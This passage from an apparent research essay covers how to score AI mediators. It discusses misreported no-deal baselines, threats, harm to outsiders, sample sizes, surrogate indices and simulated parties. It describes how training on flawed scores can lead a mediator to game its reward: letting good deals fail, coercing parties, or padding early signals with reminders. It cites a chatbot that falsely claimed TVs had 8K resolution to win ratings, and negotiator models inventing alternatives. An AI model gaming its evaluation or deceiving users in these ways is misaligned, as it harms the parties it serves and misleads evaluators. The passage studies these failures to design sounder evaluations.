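Parties may also have a reason to lie. Suppose a party would get 40 points without a deal but claims it would get 55, hoping for better terms. If it then signs an agreement worth 50, its true gain is 50 − 40 = 10, but the evaluator records 50 − 55 = −5.

The mediator would lose points for an agreement that helped everyone. If its developer trained it on many such cases, it might learn to let good agreements fail, or to hold out for at least 55 for the party that exaggerated. Holding out would reward that party for exaggerating and leave the other party with less.

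A party has much less reason to exaggerate how well it would do with no deal if the evaluator collects its statement separately and never shows it to the mediator or the other party. An inflated claim then can't improve the terms, although a party that doubts the evaluator's promise of secrecy may exaggerate anyway. Evidence such as a written offer from another buyer, when it exists, helps the evaluator check the claim.

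A party that claimed 55 and signed for 50 may have exaggerated, but it may also have told the truth and then made a mistake or given in to pressure. In TASMAN, the researchers set the thresholds themselves, so the parties that accepted less really were worse off. An evaluator who lowered every claim to match the agreement would miss losses like these.

A mediator can also distort a party's estimate of its no-deal outcome. Suppose a party would get 40 without a deal, but the mediator persuades it that it would get only 25, and it signs for 30. If the evaluator asks afterwards, the party will report a gain of 5, although it is 10 worse off than it would have been with no deal. The evaluator should therefore record the party's estimate before the party has any contact with the mediator.

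Parties may also use language models to negotiate for them, and the models sometimes invent alternatives. In the house negotiations, Shah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini made up a BATNA 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for humans. With 100 negotiations per model, these differences could easily be due to chance, and newer models may behave differently. Models invented alternatives more often when the researchers left out background such as the prices of similar houses. When playing the seller, o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano also often revealed the lowest price they would accept, despite instructions not to.

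States can have a reason to make themselves look weaker. *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (2012) uses a game-theoretic model in which states worry that changing their policies under an agreement will weaken their alternatives to it. States that would be weakened this way need compensation before they will accept deep cooperation, so other states have an incentive to claim falsely that they are vulnerable too, either to receive compensation or to avoid paying it. An evaluator who believed such a claim would underestimate how well the state would do without a deal and overestimate its gain from one. Since parties can have reasons to overstate or understate their alternatives, lowering every stated alternative by a fixed amount would not be a reliable correction.

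### Why a perfect signature rate is suspect

Private information also limits how many good agreements any mediator can get. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. They proved that, in general, no procedure can make every worthwhile deal happen if both sides take part voluntarily, both have a reason to be honest, and no outsider puts in money.

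Suppose a mediator asks both sides for their values and sets the price halfway between them. The object is worth 80 to the buyer. The seller will honestly report her value, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If it is 30, an honest buyer pays 55 and gains 25, but a buyer who claims a value of 60 pays only 45 and gains 35. He loses the deal by lying if the seller's value is between 60 and 80. But over all the seller's possible values, his average gain is 21 if he claims 60 and only 16 if he tells the truth. So he has a reason to lie, and if he does, a quarter of the worthwhile deals fail.

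A different pricing rule could make him honest, but it would be expensive. The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that a party has a reason to be honest only if it receives the entire gain from the trade. If the buyer's value is 80 and the seller's is 30, the buyer would pay only 30 and the seller would receive 80. Each would gain 50, but the trade creates only 50, so someone else would have to supply the other 50. A powerful state can do this by offering aid to both sides, but the agreement may weaken when the aid stops.

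Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that the theorem applies only when the parties are uncertain whether there is anything to gain from trading. If everyone knows that the object is worth at least 60 to the buyer and at most 40 to the seller, a fixed price of 50 always works. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that money has the same value to a party whether or not it gets the object, and show that fully efficient trade is then sometimes possible, for example when private information doesn't affect the parties' preferences too strongly.

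High agreement rates are therefore not always suspicious. In Liang and Xu's contracts, a profitable deal was always available, and both sides had the information to know it. In TERMS-Bench, every model except GPT-4o-mini closed more than 90% of the possible deals despite hidden limits, but their opponent followed fixed formulas instead of trying to get the best result for itself.

A mediator that gets a signature in every one of several hundred varied disputes may have received only easy cases, or the parties may have been unusually open with each other. It may also have persuaded some of them to sign agreements that were worse for them than no deal. In some real disputes, no terms would benefit both sides, so a signature means at least one party gained nothing or lost. A perfect signature rate doesn't prove this happened, but it is a good reason to check what each party gained or lost.

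### Threats and later changes

A party can make almost any agreement look beneficial by threatening to make the alternative worse. Suppose a developer would get 40 without a deal. A rival threatens to cut off the developer's chip supply, which would leave it with 20, so the developer signs a deal worth 30. That is 10 more than it would get if the rival carried out the threat, but 10 less than it would have had with no deal and no threat.

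To choose between these baselines, the evaluator can ask what the rival would have done if the talks had never taken place. If it was going to stop selling the chips anyway, the right baseline is 20. If it made the threat only to force a signature, the baseline should stay at 40. A claimant's warning that she will go to court usually belongs in the baseline, because a trial would normally follow if the parties didn't settle. With rival states, the evaluator may be unable to find out, and should then report the gain against both baselines.

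The mediator's threats should never lower the baseline, because it could then improve its score by frightening people. The mediator may still truthfully tell a defendant that a court can penalize him for not paying, since that risk existed before the mediator mentioned it.

The no-deal outcome can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the parties. Suppose a factory agrees to buy electricity at $100 per unit for five years, when forecasters expect a market price of $110. The expected gain is $10 per unit. If the market price then falls to $70, the factory loses $30 per unit compared with no deal.

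The evaluator should record both the expected gain and the actual gain. The expected gain is a fairer measure of the mediator's work on a single case, because the mediator couldn't have known that the price would fall. The actual gain shows how the agreement affected the factory. Over many unrelated agreements, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. If actual gains are still consistently lower than expected ones, whoever made the estimates was probably too optimistic about the agreements or too pessimistic about the alternatives.

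An agreement can itself also weaken a party's alternatives. A state that has dismantled its weapons can't quickly rebuild them, and a developer that has shared its testing methods with a rival can't take them back. If the evaluator asks in the third year what such a party would have if it left now, the answer may be much worse than at signing. The agreement would then look more valuable because it had made the party more dependent. The evaluator should instead compare the party's result with what it would have had by the third year if it had never signed.

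Payments between the parties don't reliably show who needed compensation for this dependence. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* presents a model in which the more vulnerable state sometimes offers a payment to the less vulnerable one. An evaluator who assumed that the state receiving money was the more vulnerable one could get the comparison backwards.

### Gains at the expense of outsiders

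An agreement can benefit everyone who signs it and still do more harm than good. Suppose two companies that rent out computing power agree to stop undercutting each other's prices. Each gains $20 million a year. Their customers lose $60 million a year because they pay higher prices and go without some computing power they would have bought at the old prices. The companies have good reason to comply with the agreement and renew it, so a mediator scored only on the parties' results would get an excellent score.

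The evaluator can estimate the gains of affected outsiders in the same way as those of the parties. It should report them separately from the gains of the parties that signed, because in a combined total, a large benefit to companies could cancel out the harm to their customers. Outsiders usually don't take part in the talks, so the evaluator can't rely on the mediator or the parties to describe their position and will often need an independent valuation.

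Some losses to outsiders should not count against the mediator. If two companies sign a better contract, a competing supplier may lose a customer it had no right to keep. The evaluator should decide before the talks which outsiders to include in the score. Good candidates are people whose safety is at risk and people the agreement is supposed to protect, such as the public in an agreement on testing AI models.

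Outsiders can also benefit from an agreement. A ceasefire may do little for either government but save thousands of civilians, and a mediator scored only on the governments' gains would get almost no credit for it. Including the civilians' gains in the score would give the mediator a reason to keep working on the ceasefire, though it should still have to report any loss to either government.

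## Scoring when outcomes take years and cases are few

Whether an agreement still holds after five years shows far more about an AI mediator than whether it was signed, but these results come late, are few, and depend partly on later events such as elections and recessions. These problems need separate remedies. Collecting more cases, for example, reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make results arrive sooner.

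### Scores that arrive after the model has gone

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many tests of language models into one number. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. A five-year follow-up would last about 37 times as long as that median lead.

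A foreign ministry may keep using a model it trusts for years after that model loses first place. But even a two-year-old score may describe a very different system from the one now on offer. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or 28 points in two years. By comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3, released seven months apart, differ by only about 10 points. The index doesn't measure mediation, so a newer model could still be a worse mediator.

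A score that arrives after a model is retired can still help developers and evaluators judge later models. A developer may train several generations of models on the same reward. If agreements mediated by three generations in a row break early, the reward is probably at fault, and the fourth generation is likely to have the same weakness. Late results also show whether early signals predicted them, which an evaluator needs to know before relying on those signals for a new model.

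Late results can also help the parties. If agreements with a certain review clause keep failing in their third year, parties to newer agreements with the same clause can change it in time. A customer can also hold back part of the developer's fee, so that the developer still has a reason to care about the result after replacing the model. For example, a court could pay the last fifth only once it knows how many agreements lasted three years.

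Training on late results is harder. A developer can train a new model to respond as an old one did in conversations that led to lasting agreements, but the new model learns only from what the old one tried. If the new model finds a better way to handle a disputed clause, nobody will know for years whether it works.

### How many agreements a comparison takes

Say that 60% of one mediator's agreements survive for five years and 70% of another's do. An evaluator who wants to detect this difference has to choose two error rates. At the usual 5% level, the evaluator would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the mediators were equally good. With 80% power, the evaluator would detect the real difference 80% of the time. The number of agreements needed from each mediator is then about

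n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the survival rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For 60% and 70%, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350 agreements per mediator. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences are very expensive to detect:

| Survival rates | Agreements needed per mediator |
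|---|---|
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |
| 60% and 90% | about 30 |

The formula assumes that the evaluator knows how every agreement turned out, so a data set with many censored cases needs to be larger.

With only 20 agreements per mediator, the evaluator would have about a 10% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70%. A statistically significant result would also overstate the difference, because the observed gap has to be about 30 points to reach significance, three times the real one. A developer who tested many mediators on 20 agreements each and promoted the ones with significant results would mostly promote lucky ones.

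Small claims courts can supply enough cases. The Montana court described earlier sent 358 cases to mediation in about five years, so it would need about ten years to give two mediators 350 cases each. Busier courts would need much less time.

Peace agreements are far scarcer. Högbladh's *Peace Agreements 1975-2011* lists 216, or about six a year. At that rate, two AI mediators splitting all the world's peace agreements between them would need about 120 years to collect 350 each. Her later article, *Peace Agreements in Armed Conflicts* (2021), describes an update with 355 agreements. The data set includes failed agreements as well as successful ones, so it is suitable for studying how long agreements last.

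The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has built an online simulator for drafting a peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing The Economist, reports that the simulator draws on an archive of 374 peace agreements. CSIS's own account of its research, *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, gives the number as 333, covering 1989 to 2018 and drawn from the same Uppsala University program as Högbladh's data. The two figures may refer to different versions of the archive. Even 374 agreements would provide enough cases for only one of the two mediators in the comparison above, and human negotiators reached them with many different mediators or none.

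The archive also gives the simulator no information on which agreements last. CSIS's researchers gave a language model the full texts to search, so that it could describe what peace agreements usually contain and draft new ones. The simulator's scores come from a survey described in CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*. Experts rated 20 possible provisions from 0 to 10 on how well each would satisfy Ukraine, Russia, the United States, and Europe, and on how willing each party would be to compromise. The simulator then compares each party's satisfaction with a minimum based on its BATNA. This could help negotiators find terms that everyone might sign, but testing whether agreements with high scores last longer would require data on past outcomes.

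### Pooling different kinds of dispute

An evaluator with 12 treaties and 400 rent disputes could pool them to get a larger sample, but should first adjust for case mix because treaties and rent agreements may not be equally easy to keep. The evaluator should then pool the differences between each type's actual and expected survival rates.

For example, a mediator's rent agreements survive 5 percentage points more often than expected. It has also mediated 12 treaties, of which 9 have survived, when the expected number was 6. That puts its treaties 25 points above expectation, but with so few cases, much of this could be luck. Partial pooling combines the two figures:

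estimated advantage in treaties = [n / (n + k)] × 25 + [k / (n + k)] × 5

Here n is the number of treaties, and k is the number of treaties at which the evaluator would trust the treaty record and the rent record equally. If k is 36, the treaty record gets a weight of 12/48, and the estimated advantage is 10 points.

The choice of k is an assumption about how far a mediator's skill carries over from one kind of dispute to another. It may not carry over far, since a mediator that is good at setting up payment plans may not be good at designing the penalties that keep states from cheating on a deep arms treaty. There are too few treaties to check whether the mediators that do well in one kind of dispute also do well in the other, so the best option is to try several values of k. With k at 12, the estimated advantage is 15 points, and with k at 108 it is 7.

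Broader definitions also produce more cases. *PA-X Peace Agreement Database and Dataset Version 1* (Bell, Badanjak and colleagues) records more than 1,500 formal peace agreements since 1990, from different stages of peace processes. But a ceasefire, a framework agreement, and a timetable for carrying it out can all belong to the same attempt to end a war. If the war resumes, all three may fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one agreement would.

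Statisticians adjust for correlated outcomes within a peace process by dividing the number of agreements by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of agreements in each process and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If 350 agreements come from 70 processes with five agreements each, and r is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 350 / 3 ≈ 117 independent agreements.

The evaluator also has to decide which agreements belong to the same peace process. Kapshuk (2021) compares the Uppsala data with PA-X and points out that it is often unclear whether an agreement continues an existing process or starts a new one. The two data sets group agreements differently in 30 conflicts, including those in Liberia, Mali, and Sierra Leone. An evaluator who can't decide between two groupings should calculate the result under both.

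### Events after the signing

Even with thousands of independent cases, the evaluator would still need to separate the mediator's contribution from the effects of later events. In *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?*, CSIS reports that outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence after a ceasefire, though not minor clashes. A mediator's record could therefore depend on whether a foreign government decides to send monitors after the mediator's work is finished.

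According to CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, peace deals tend to fail because neither side can be sure that the other won't use the pause to regroup and attack. Domestic politics and economic shocks make this fear worse. A mediator can address the fear, for example by proposing that both armies withdraw in stages or that outside states guarantee the terms, but it can do very little about a recession. Failures caused by this fear should therefore count more heavily against the mediator than failures caused by a recession.

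Outside events also make good and bad mediators harder to tell apart as time passes. If 80% of mediator A's agreements and 70% of mediator B's survive their first year, and outside events then break 15% of each mediator's surviving agreements each year, about 42% of A's agreements and 37% of B's are left after five years. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 5, and the number of agreements needed to detect it rises from about 290 per mediator to about 1,370.

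A small gap after five years is therefore weak evidence that the mediators were equally good. Evaluators may still need to follow agreements for more than a year. If A's agreements have better procedures for settling later disputes, the gap could widen over time, and a one-year check would miss most of the benefit.

The evaluator can remove some of this noise by comparing agreements that went through the same events. If a fall in oil prices hits a region where both A and B have mediated, comparing their agreements there is more informative than comparing them with agreements in places where prices held steady. Random assignment makes such comparisons fair on average, but chance can still skew a small sample. If eight of A's 20 agreements happen to be in one country, a single coup could ruin its record.

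### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a late outcome. Cancer researchers use tumor size this way because survival can take years to measure. For a mediated agreement, an evaluator might use the first payment, the first inspection, or the number of complaints in the first year.

A good prediction isn't enough. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion, which says that once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

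P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

where Y is the late outcome, S the surrogate, X what was known beforehand, and W the treatment. Here the treatment is the choice of mediator. If two similar agreements had the same first year, they should be equally likely to last, whichever mediator produced them. The criterion fails if one mediator also improves the agreement in a way that the first year doesn't reveal, such as by adding a clause that matters only in a crisis.

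One surrogate will rarely capture everything a mediator does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use two sets of data. Older records contain the surrogates and the late outcome, and a new experiment contains the treatment and the surrogates but no late outcome yet. The older records give the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome for cases with given surrogates and background:

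index(s, x) = average of Y when S = s and X = x

The researchers calculate this index for each case in the new experiment. The predicted long-term effect is the average index with the new treatment minus the average without it.

Suppose that in old records, an on-time first payment raises an agreement's predicted chance of lasting by 30 percentage points, and a formal complaint lowers it by 20. In an experiment, a new mediator raises the share of on-time first payments by 10 points and lowers the share of agreements with complaints by 5 points. The predicted effect on survival is 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 points.

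This prediction depends on three assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires of a test of mediators |
|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Cases go to the two mediators at random, or differ only in ways the evaluator has recorded |
| Surrogacy | The early measurements capture everything about the choice of mediator that affects the late outcome (Prentice's criterion) |
| Comparability | An agreement with a given early record is as likely to last now as it was in the old records |

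Random assignment guarantees unconfoundedness but not the other two assumptions. Comparability is a particular worry for AI mediators because five-year outcomes always come from older models or from human mediators.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in California in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict this result from only the first few quarters of Riverside data, using an index built from the records of 13,725 people in three other counties.

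| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result. The average effect over those six quarters was nearly twice that result, because the program helped most at the beginning and the benefit then faded. Beardsley found a similar pattern with mediation by powerful states.

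Technology companies often use a simpler correction. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how the industry measures long-term effects, describes the "autosurrogate", the short-term effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. In Riverside, multiplying the six-quarter effect by 0.55 would have given the right answer, but nobody could have known that factor without long-term results from elsewhere.

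The test is encouraging, but it was easier than predicting whether a treaty will hold. The surrogates included employment in the first six quarters, and the nine-year average they had to predict included those same quarters. All four counties also ran versions of the same program. A mediator's first-year record would have to predict events that may be unlike anything in that year, such as how the parties behave after a change of government.

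The prediction also depends heavily on the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped surrogacy, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without comparability, the range was from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. Comparability failed their statistical test at six quarters, although the prediction turned out well. They could run such tests only because they already had the nine-year results. An evaluator who has only early results for a new mediator can't test surrogacy or comparability.

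Both assumptions can fail because of an unmeasured factor. For example, parties that trust each other may make their first payments on time and also keep their agreement for years. If a new mediator gets more first payments made on time without increasing trust, the index will overestimate the mediator's effect on whether agreements last. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that surrogacy can fail in this way even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for handling such hidden causes, and *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) addresses cases where researchers can't be sure that surrogacy holds.

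### When the early signal becomes the target

Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. People who click on an informative ad are more likely to buy the product, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales, but a misleading headline can attract many more clicks without making anyone want the product. They recommend using several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the website, because a treatment is less likely to raise all of them without affecting sales.

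A language model trained on a surrogate has thousands of practice cases in which to find ways to raise its score without making agreements last longer. Suppose the parties to each agreement must file a report after the first year, and the parties to half the agreements file on time. In the old records, 80% of the agreements with on-time reports last five years, compared with 40% of the rest, so 60% last overall.

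A developer then trains a mediator to get more reports filed on time, and the share rises to 90%. The surrogate index predicts that

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

of agreements will last. But the mediator got this result by sending the parties constant reminders. A report on time used to be a sign that the parties were organized and took the agreement seriously, and now it mostly shows that they read their messages. Five years later, only 60% of the agreements with on-time reports have lasted, and 20% of the others:

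0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

| | Reports on time | Agreements that last |
|---|---|---|
| Old mediator | 50% | 60% |
| New mediator, predicted | 90% | 76% |
| New mediator, actual | 90% | 56% |

The prediction was 20 points too high, for two reasons. If the reminders had changed only the filing of reports, 60% of agreements would have lasted, as before. The prediction would still have been 16 points too high, because it assumed that a filed report meant the same thing as it did before the reminders. The other 4 points reflect a real drop in the share of agreements that lasted, perhaps because the mediator spent its time on reminders instead of asking whether the parties could meet their obligations.

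This is a case of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* mentions a business example, in which a change increases customers' short-term engagement but drives more of them away in the long run.

Optimizing for a surrogate index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to learn a rule for choosing who receives an intervention, then tracked revenue for 18 months. Estimates based on the index became indistinguishable from the true effect after the first month. By contrast, rules learned directly from the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing practice. But a mediator that writes its own messages can invent new ways to raise an early measure, such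 as the number of reports filed, whereas a targeting rule only decides who receives an intervention.

A developer can look for the problem before training by checking whether earlier versions of its mediator that raised the filing rate also raised survival. This is more useful than knowing that agreements with on-time reports lasted longer in the old records, which doesn't show that getting more reports filed makes agreements last. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), written in collaboration with the delivery company DoorDash, studies how to infer long-term effects from a collection of past experiments. A developer of treaty mediators would struggle to build such a collection as quickly as a company that runs many experiments a year.

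### Deciding when to score

The simplest approach is to publish separate scores at fixed dates and leave the later ones blank until the results are in. The dates should suit the kind of agreement. CSIS reports that most ceasefires have minor failures within 10 days and that larger failures tend to come between 65 and 193 days, so checks after two weeks and after 200 days would catch many failures of both kinds. For small claims, the evaluator could check twice in the first 18 months, much as the researchers in Maine did. For a treaty, it could check at ratification, at the first inspection, and on the first, third, and fifth anniversaries. Setting the dates before the parties sign prevents a developer from choosing the day its mediator looks best.

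With staged scores, an evaluator reports only what is known at each stage. In the reminders example, the evaluator would report after one year that 90% of the agreements had reports on time, and would not yet report on five-year survival. But a developer that has to train a model now will use whatever scores are available. If those cover only the first year, training can reward the mediator for postponing the hardest obligations until the second year.

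A provisional score gives the developer an estimate of the final result, which the evaluator revises as evidence comes in. The mediator with the reminders would start at 76%. Suppose that, among agreements with on-time reports, 90% of those in the old records were still holding after two years, but only 78% of the new mediator's are. Of every 90 old agreements in this group that lasted two years, 80 lasted five. The evaluator would therefore lower the forecast for the new mediator's agreements with on-time reports from 80% to 78% × 80/90 ≈ 69%. That is closer to the true figure of 60% but still too high, because the evaluator has assumed that the new agreements will break no faster in later years than the old ones did.

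Revisions can also come too late. In two years, a developer could train several more models on the inflated score, and it could keep advertising the 76% long after the evaluator had lowered it. The evaluator should keep every earlier forecast next to the final result. If only 56% of the agreements with a forecast of around 76% last, everyone can see how much to discount the next forecast.

A third approach is to keep using the index but regularly check it against later outcomes, and stop using it when the two diverge. Athey and colleagues suggest testing an index on intermediate outcomes, so the check doesn't have to wait five years. Here, a problem would already show in the second year, because the new mediator's agreements with on-time reports are holding less often than the old records predict. By the formula above, telling 78% from 90% takes about 140 such agreements per mediator. A large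 court could supply that many, but a foreign ministry probably couldn't.

For an even earlier warning, the developer could turn off the reminders for a random tenth of agreements and see how many reports still arrive on time. If the on-time share falls back to about half, the higher filing rate came from the reminders, and the evaluator should stop counting it as a sign that the agreements will last.

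For courts and other settings with many cases, it is probably best to train on a provisional score, check the index behind it every year, and publish the staged results. There are too few treaties to build a reliable index or to notice when it fails. Evaluators can still publish staged results for each treaty and explain what happened, but developers should be very cautious about training a mediator on those results.

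## Using simulated parties to stand in for the years after signing

A simulation can cover the five years after a signing in minutes. Language models play the parties, and the developer records whether the agreement survives. The result is a kind of surrogate for the real outcome, available before the real parties have carried out any of their obligations.

### How a simulated follow-up would work

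Suppose two AI companies, A and B, agree in a practice mediation to give outside testers 30 days with each new model before release. The mediator's developer gives the simulated A and B the signed text, along with a private profile for each covering its company's finances, goals, and what it would have without the agreement.

A program then draws events for each simulated year from a list with set probabilities, such as a 10% chance that a major investor pulls out. Each simulated company learns of these events and of whatever it could realistically observe about its rival. It decides privately whether to comply, ask for new terms, break the agreement, or leave. One run might look like this:

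| Year | Event | Company A | Company B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Complies | Complies | Holds |
| 2 | The testers develop a faster method | Proposes 20 days of testing | Accepts | Holds, with new terms |
| 3 | A third company releases a much better model | Releases its own model untested | Complies | Broken |

This agreement lasted two of the five years. The program reruns the five years perhaps 200 times with different events, and the reward could be the average share of that period for which the agreement held.

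The developer can test two drafts against the same 200 sequences of events, so that neither benefits from easier events. It can also run the simulation with no agreement to estimate each party's no-deal outcome. Tracking real agreements after signing allows neither comparison, but both are only as reliable as the simulated parties.

### Giving feedback after the outcome

The nearest tested method is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RLHS*. It addresses a weakness in training chatbots on people's ratings. Someone who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making that guess too optimistic.

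The researchers trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants, and online courses. In the shopping setting, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer can't. A language model plays the customer, asks the chatbot questions, and then picks a television or buys nothing. The simulation reveals whether the purchase met the requirement. After learning the outcomes of two such conversations, the customer chooses the one with better service, and the researchers train the chatbot on thousands of these choices. With immediate feedback, the customer makes this choice before learning the outcomes.

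To check the advice, the researchers calculated each customer's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scores 0.8. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta:

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
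|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, but the average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one but still provided most of the benefit.

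Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The first ratings were nearly equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the version trained with hindsight. After people learned the outcome, the immediate-feedback version's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight version's was 3.71. Regret, measured by letting buyers return the item, was 64% with the immediate-feedback version and 23% with the hindsight version. The purchases were make-believe and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, but the result is encouraging because training on simulated customers helped real people. Two mediators with the same signature rate could likewise differ in how well their agreements hold once the obligations fall due.

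The researchers also worked out how much a simulation can miss by stopping early. Suppose each year counts γ times as much as the year before, and a party's result in any year lies between r_min and r_max. Stopping after year N can then change the measured difference between two mediators by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and yearly results run from 0 to 1, discounted totals can differ by at most 10. A simulation that stops after year five could be wrong by up to 5.3, and one that stops after year 20 by up to 1.1. Like a first-year score, a short simulation would let a mediator gain by postponing bad results. But the formula assumes the simulated years are accurate, and a longer simulation has more time to become inaccurate.

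### When the parties respond to each other

In the shopping test, a list of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. But the simulator has to predict whether company A would release an untested model in year three, because no list can give the answer, and the prediction affects what company B does next.

Suppose each simulated party makes the same choice as the real one 95% of the time. Two parties that each make one choice a year make ten choices in five years. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten choices match is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An early error can also change what follows, for example if B retaliates for a breach that the real A would not have committed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with several stages may need a simulation that adapts as events unfold.

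Their method also depends on keeping the chatbot's words away from the model that simulates the outcome. That model can still be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it wrong by exaggerating. A mediator's developer can withhold the conversation from the simulated parties but has to show them the agreement. If the mediator drafted it, the mediator can still influence them through the wording.

Withholding the conversation also has a drawback, because simulated parties that read only the text have no information about how the talks went. In Pruitt and colleagues' study, this predicted long-term success better than the terms did. The developer could run the follow-up with and without the conversation. If an agreement lasts only when the simulated parties have read the mediator's messages, the mediator may have built real trust, or it may have found phrases that sway language models.

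### Whether simulated parties behave like real ones

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* gives some evidence on ordinary disputes. Its system, AgentMediation, simulated more than 14,000 mediations using 330 civil cases from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. Each mediation has an introduction, opening statements, a proposal from the mediator, bargaining, and a final solution. Researchers can give the parties one of five conflict styles, such as competing or accommodating.

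To test the simulator's realism, legal experts wrote their own versions of 20 of the mediations, and experts then compared these with the simulated versions. On most of the 18 aspects compared, they usually saw no difference. But they preferred the simulated parties' communication in half the disputes and the human-written parties' in only 5%. On avoiding offense, they favored the simulated parties by 30% to 5%. The researchers count such results as a strength, but in a simulator that has to predict whether an agreement will last, these results are a concern because real disputants may be ruder and harder to deal with.

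The researchers also checked the model that rates the finished mediations. Three experts rated 50 cases on each measure, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Measure | Model judge and experts | Experts with each other | Different models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.358 | 0.344 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
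| Consensus | 0.519 | 0.529 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Litigation risk | 0.672 | 0.613 | 0.68 to 0.77 |

The model judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors the model, because its ratings were checked against the experts' majority view, which is less erratic than any one expert's. When rating consensus, the three models agreed with each other far more than with the experts, so a panel of three models would not provide three independent opinions.

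Litigation risk has the best agreement with experts and sounds closest to durability, but it is a guess about what the parties will do next. The high kappa shows that the model and the experts make similar guesses, but no simulated party ever went to court, so the guesses were never tested. The rating may even favor bad agreements. When all the parties were accommodating, they were less satisfied than compromising parties (53 against 59 out of 100), yet their litigation risk was the lowest of any style. A mediator trained to reduce this rating could learn to get people to give in. AgentMediation warns that accommodation may produce surface agreement at the expense of a lasting solution.

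There is much less evidence on states. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that directly evaluated AI for statecraft or used a strategy game as a substitute. It reports that simulations rarely account for whether terms last. Governments may have done secret work that such a search can't find and outsiders can't check.

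*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. Each group chose from menus of three to six actions. The models' choices matched the students' 25 to 54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16 to 33% in the second. Picking at random would match about 17 to 33% of the time, so the second-round results are roughly what chance would give.

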